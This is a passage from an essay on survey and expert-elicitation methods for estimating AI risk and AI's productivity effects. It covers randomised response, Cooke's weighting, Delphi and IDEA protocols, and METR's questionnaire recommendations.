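These results are a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the future well. There is some evidence for this over short periods, but none over several decades.

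There are also other explanations. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, so someone with an unusual opinion will often predict the group badly. People near the middle of the group would then score better even if the whole group were wrong. This tendency can't fully explain the table, since the best-scoring superforecasters gave an extinction risk less than a quarter of their own group's median, but there were only 16 of those superforecasters and only five best-scoring experts.

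### Hiding each person's answer

For employees who are afraid of being identified, anonymity may matter more than payment. Randomised response can protect them even from the organisation that collects the answers. Each employee privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she truthfully answers a question such as "Do you think this model is too dangerous to release?" Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell whether she gave it because of her opinion or because the coin landed heads.

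The organiser can still estimate the share of people, *t*, who really think the model is too dangerous. Half of the staff say "yes" because of the coin, and a fraction *t* of the other half say "yes" because they mean it:

share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5*t*

so *t* = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1. If 240 out of 400 people answer "yes", which is 60%, the estimate is that 20% of the staff think the model is too dangerous.

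The coin tosses add a lot of noise. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*)

which is just under ten percentage points for 400 people. A direct question would have a margin of about four points, and it would take roughly six times as many people to get the same precision with the coin.

For a staff survey of 16 people, the margin of error is 48 points, so an estimate of 20% would be compatible with anything from none of the staff to two-thirds of them. Ten "yes" answers would suggest that a quarter of the group were worried, but even if nobody was, the coins alone would produce ten or more about 23% of the time. Anthropic also couldn't have followed up with the people who gave worrying answers in its survey of 16, because it wouldn't have known who they were. That would have removed one source of pressure on respondents, but also the chance to correct a real misunderstanding.

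A list experiment randomly divides the staff in two instead of using a coin. One half gets a list of three harmless statements, such as "I usually work from home", and the other half gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. People report only *how many* statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 1.7, about 20% of the staff agree with the sensitive statement. Answers to the harmless statements also vary, so the estimate is usually even noisier than with a coin. If individual counts typically differ from the average by 0.9, the margin of error is about 18 points with 400 people and 88 points with 16.

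*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) tested these methods against the official result of an anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi. Direct questions greatly underestimated the vote against the measure. Both indirect methods came much closer, and randomised response was the more accurate of the two. A single AI company probably has too few technical staff for either method to measure their opinions about danger reliably, so an outside organisation would have to survey several companies together and could report only a combined figure.

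### Giving better judges more weight

Surveys usually give every expert's answer the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which the analysts, but not the experts, know the answers. For each test question, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

For a well-calibrated expert, about one of 20 true answers should fall below her lowest value, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. Suppose one expert gets 2, 8, 9 and 1, while another gets 6, 5, 4 and 5. Eleven of the second expert's 20 ranges missed the answer, when only about two should have. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.83 for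 the first expert and 0.00001 for the second. The analysts set each expert's weight by multiplying this score by a measure of how narrow her ranges are, because a calibrated range of 1 to 1,000 is much less useful than one of 40 to 60. The second expert gets practically no weight because her calibration score is so low.

Researchers have long disputed whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions beats a plain average. It almost always does on the questions used to set the weights, but that is weak evidence, since an expert who got lucky on those questions also gets a high weight. A fair test uses some questions to set the weights and others to check the result. Robert Clemen tried this in 2008 on a small group of past studies and found little clear advantage for weighting. Cooke objected to Clemen's method of leaving out one question at a time, because leaving out a question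 that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question.

Colson and Cooke returned to the dispute in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). They examined 33 professional studies from other fields and used 80% of the test questions in each to set each expert's weight. On the remaining questions, the weighted average beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand tries.

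That is strong evidence that the weighted answers do better on Cooke's own measure, which multiplies calibration by informativeness. On the new questions, though, they were less well calibrated than the plain averages, and scored higher because their ranges were about twice as informative. Someone choosing between two engineering designs might accept that trade, but someone deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe might prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it.

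Cooke's method would also be difficult to use on AI risk because nobody knows which test questions are relevant. Ideally the test questions would resemble the real one, but there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. There are plenty of benchmark questions, but twenty of them may test little more than whether someone noticed how quickly AI was improving. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-run risk, so weighting people by that accuracy would probably have changed the risk estimates very little.

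The tournament's results suggest that averaging answers should take priority over weighting them. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between its most and least accurate groups of participants. That gap could be due to chance, and it is far smaller than the gain from taking everyone's median. Excluding people with no relevant skill does matter, because the institute's sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

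### Letting the experts compare notes

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The anonymity is meant to stop the most senior person from deciding the result. Rowe and Wright reviewed the evidence in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than plain averages of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two.

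Asking experts the same question over several rounds can also make their answers more alike without making them more accurate. An expert who sees that everyone else said 5% may move from 20% to 10% because she has learned something, or because she no longer wants to be the exception. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is meant to let experts learn from each other without pressure to agree. As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, each expert studies the material and gives a first estimate with written reasons. The group then discusses trends and disagreements. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, which can be the same as the first, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

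Experts answer each question in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This format aims to reduce overconfidence by having people choose their own range and then say how much they trust it. Analysts can then adjust the ranges to the same confidence level. If an expert's best guess is 20%, with a range of 10–40% and 60% confidence, the limits of an 80% range are a third further from the best guess, at roughly 7% and 47%.

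There is good evidence from outside AI. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming and colleagues asked 76 people in eight groups to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Group averages were nearly always more accurate than individual forecasts, and discussion within the groups made the averages more accurate still.

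In 2025, researchers began applying the protocol to cyberattacks that use AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task in the Cybench benchmark that a hypothetical model could solve, then asked for the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. The experts only had to judge what a given level of ability would mean, which is closer to what they know than how capable future models will be. Nobody has yet compared their answers with real attacks, and a criminal group's success rate is hard to observe.

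The method also takes experts a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides each type of attack into steps and other factors, and experts estimate each factor at several levels of AI ability. A single model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses has ten factors and five levels, so each expert would have to give 50 best guesses, along with ranges and reasons. The researchers reduced the number of estimates by skipping factors that already had at least an 85% chance without AI.

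Dividing a risk into parts makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it can magnify shared errors. If a model multiplies ten factors and the experts overestimate each by 10%, the result is about 2.6 times the correct value (1.1^10). If their errors are independent, with some factors too high and others too low, much of the error cancels.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models in place of human panellists to save experts' time. It cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with human ratings, with a positive bias. Organisers can rerun a panel of models with different wording for very little money. But copies of one model playing different experts were all trained on the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who work in different places.

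Discussion also helps less when experts disagree about fundamentals. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. Delphi and IDEA work well when people have misread the question or don't know a fact that someone else in the group knows, but the two sides in the tournament had already heard most of each other's facts.

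### Repairs that cost little

Changing the questionnaire itself takes less effort than any of these methods. For example, a survey can add finer answer options at the low end of its scale, as METR recommended to Anthropic.

Marking a probability on a line may work better than typing any number. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly gave people either a blank to fill in, a line running from 0% to 100%, or a line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked on it. With either line, fewer people answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially among those who were less comfortable with numbers. Where the answers differed in quality, those given on the lines matched people's health behaviour and outcomes slightly better. AI researchers might benefit less because they are more comfortable with numbers than most people, but so many of them also choose round numbers that a line would be worth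 trying.

Some errors near zero will remain even with a finer scale. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews evidence that people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. One reason is that answers near the end of a scale have little room for error on one side. If the right answer is 0.1%, a careless person can be 20 points too high but at most 0.1 points too low, so the mean will tend to be too high.

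Analysts can correct for this by moving answers towards the ends of the scale, for example by raising the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, an answer of 5% becomes about 1.2%, and with a power of 2 it becomes about 0.3%. They normally choose the power that would have made past forecasts most accurate. For extinction they have no past forecasts to check, so they could get almost any low figure by changing the power.

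Giving a survey a neutral title takes no extra effort. METR couldn't tell how much the hints in Anthropic's survey had affected respondents, but a company can remove such hints without knowing how large their effect is.

Defining the quantity precisely also helps. This is METR's first recommendation to companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research, and it suggests asking about the value of people's work instead of its speed. However, more precise questions are harder to answer, and METR's participants complained of fatigue, so a company would do better to ask three careful questions than twenty.

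Asking for the same quantity in several wordings shows when answers depend on the wording. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, people disagreed about which of the three value questions was the most intuitive, and using each person's preferred version gave broadly similar results. But respondents may realise that their answers will be compared, and adjust them to match. Large surveys can avoid this by randomly giving different people different wordings, as AI Impacts does. In small surveys, asking everyone two versions some weeks apart may be the best option.

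Surveying the same people again would also make it possible to compare their predictions with their later reports. METR's median respondent said that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026 and predicted a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. If the same people report a factor of 2 next year, either AI will have increased the value of their work less than they predicted, or they will have lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in March 2026. Asking them again about March 2026 would help METR tell which happened. This check would still miss an error that stays the same from year to year.

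METR has also suggested making respondents back their answers with a real sacrifice. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to do so, and some claimed they would pay more than METR thought they earned. A better version would ask people for the smallest payment they would accept to go without AI for a month, and then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the amount they named, they take the money and lose their tools. Someone whose true minimum is $2,000 has no reason to name a different amount, because if she says $3,000 she might miss an offer of $2,500, and if she says $1,000 she might have to give up AI for $1,500. METR would also like to ask employers the same question, since most of the benefit of an employee's faster work goes to the employer.

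Finally, companies could survey managers or staff who study productivity, as well as the people who use the tools. METR recommends this because managers and productivity staff are closer to decisions about what AI is worth to the company and may give more grounded answers. It has no data yet showing that they do. Managers see whether a project finished early, which an engineer who saved time on one task may overlook, but managers who approved the budget for AI tools have a reason to think the money was well spent. If managers and their teams give very different figures for the same month, the company will at least know which projects' records to check first.
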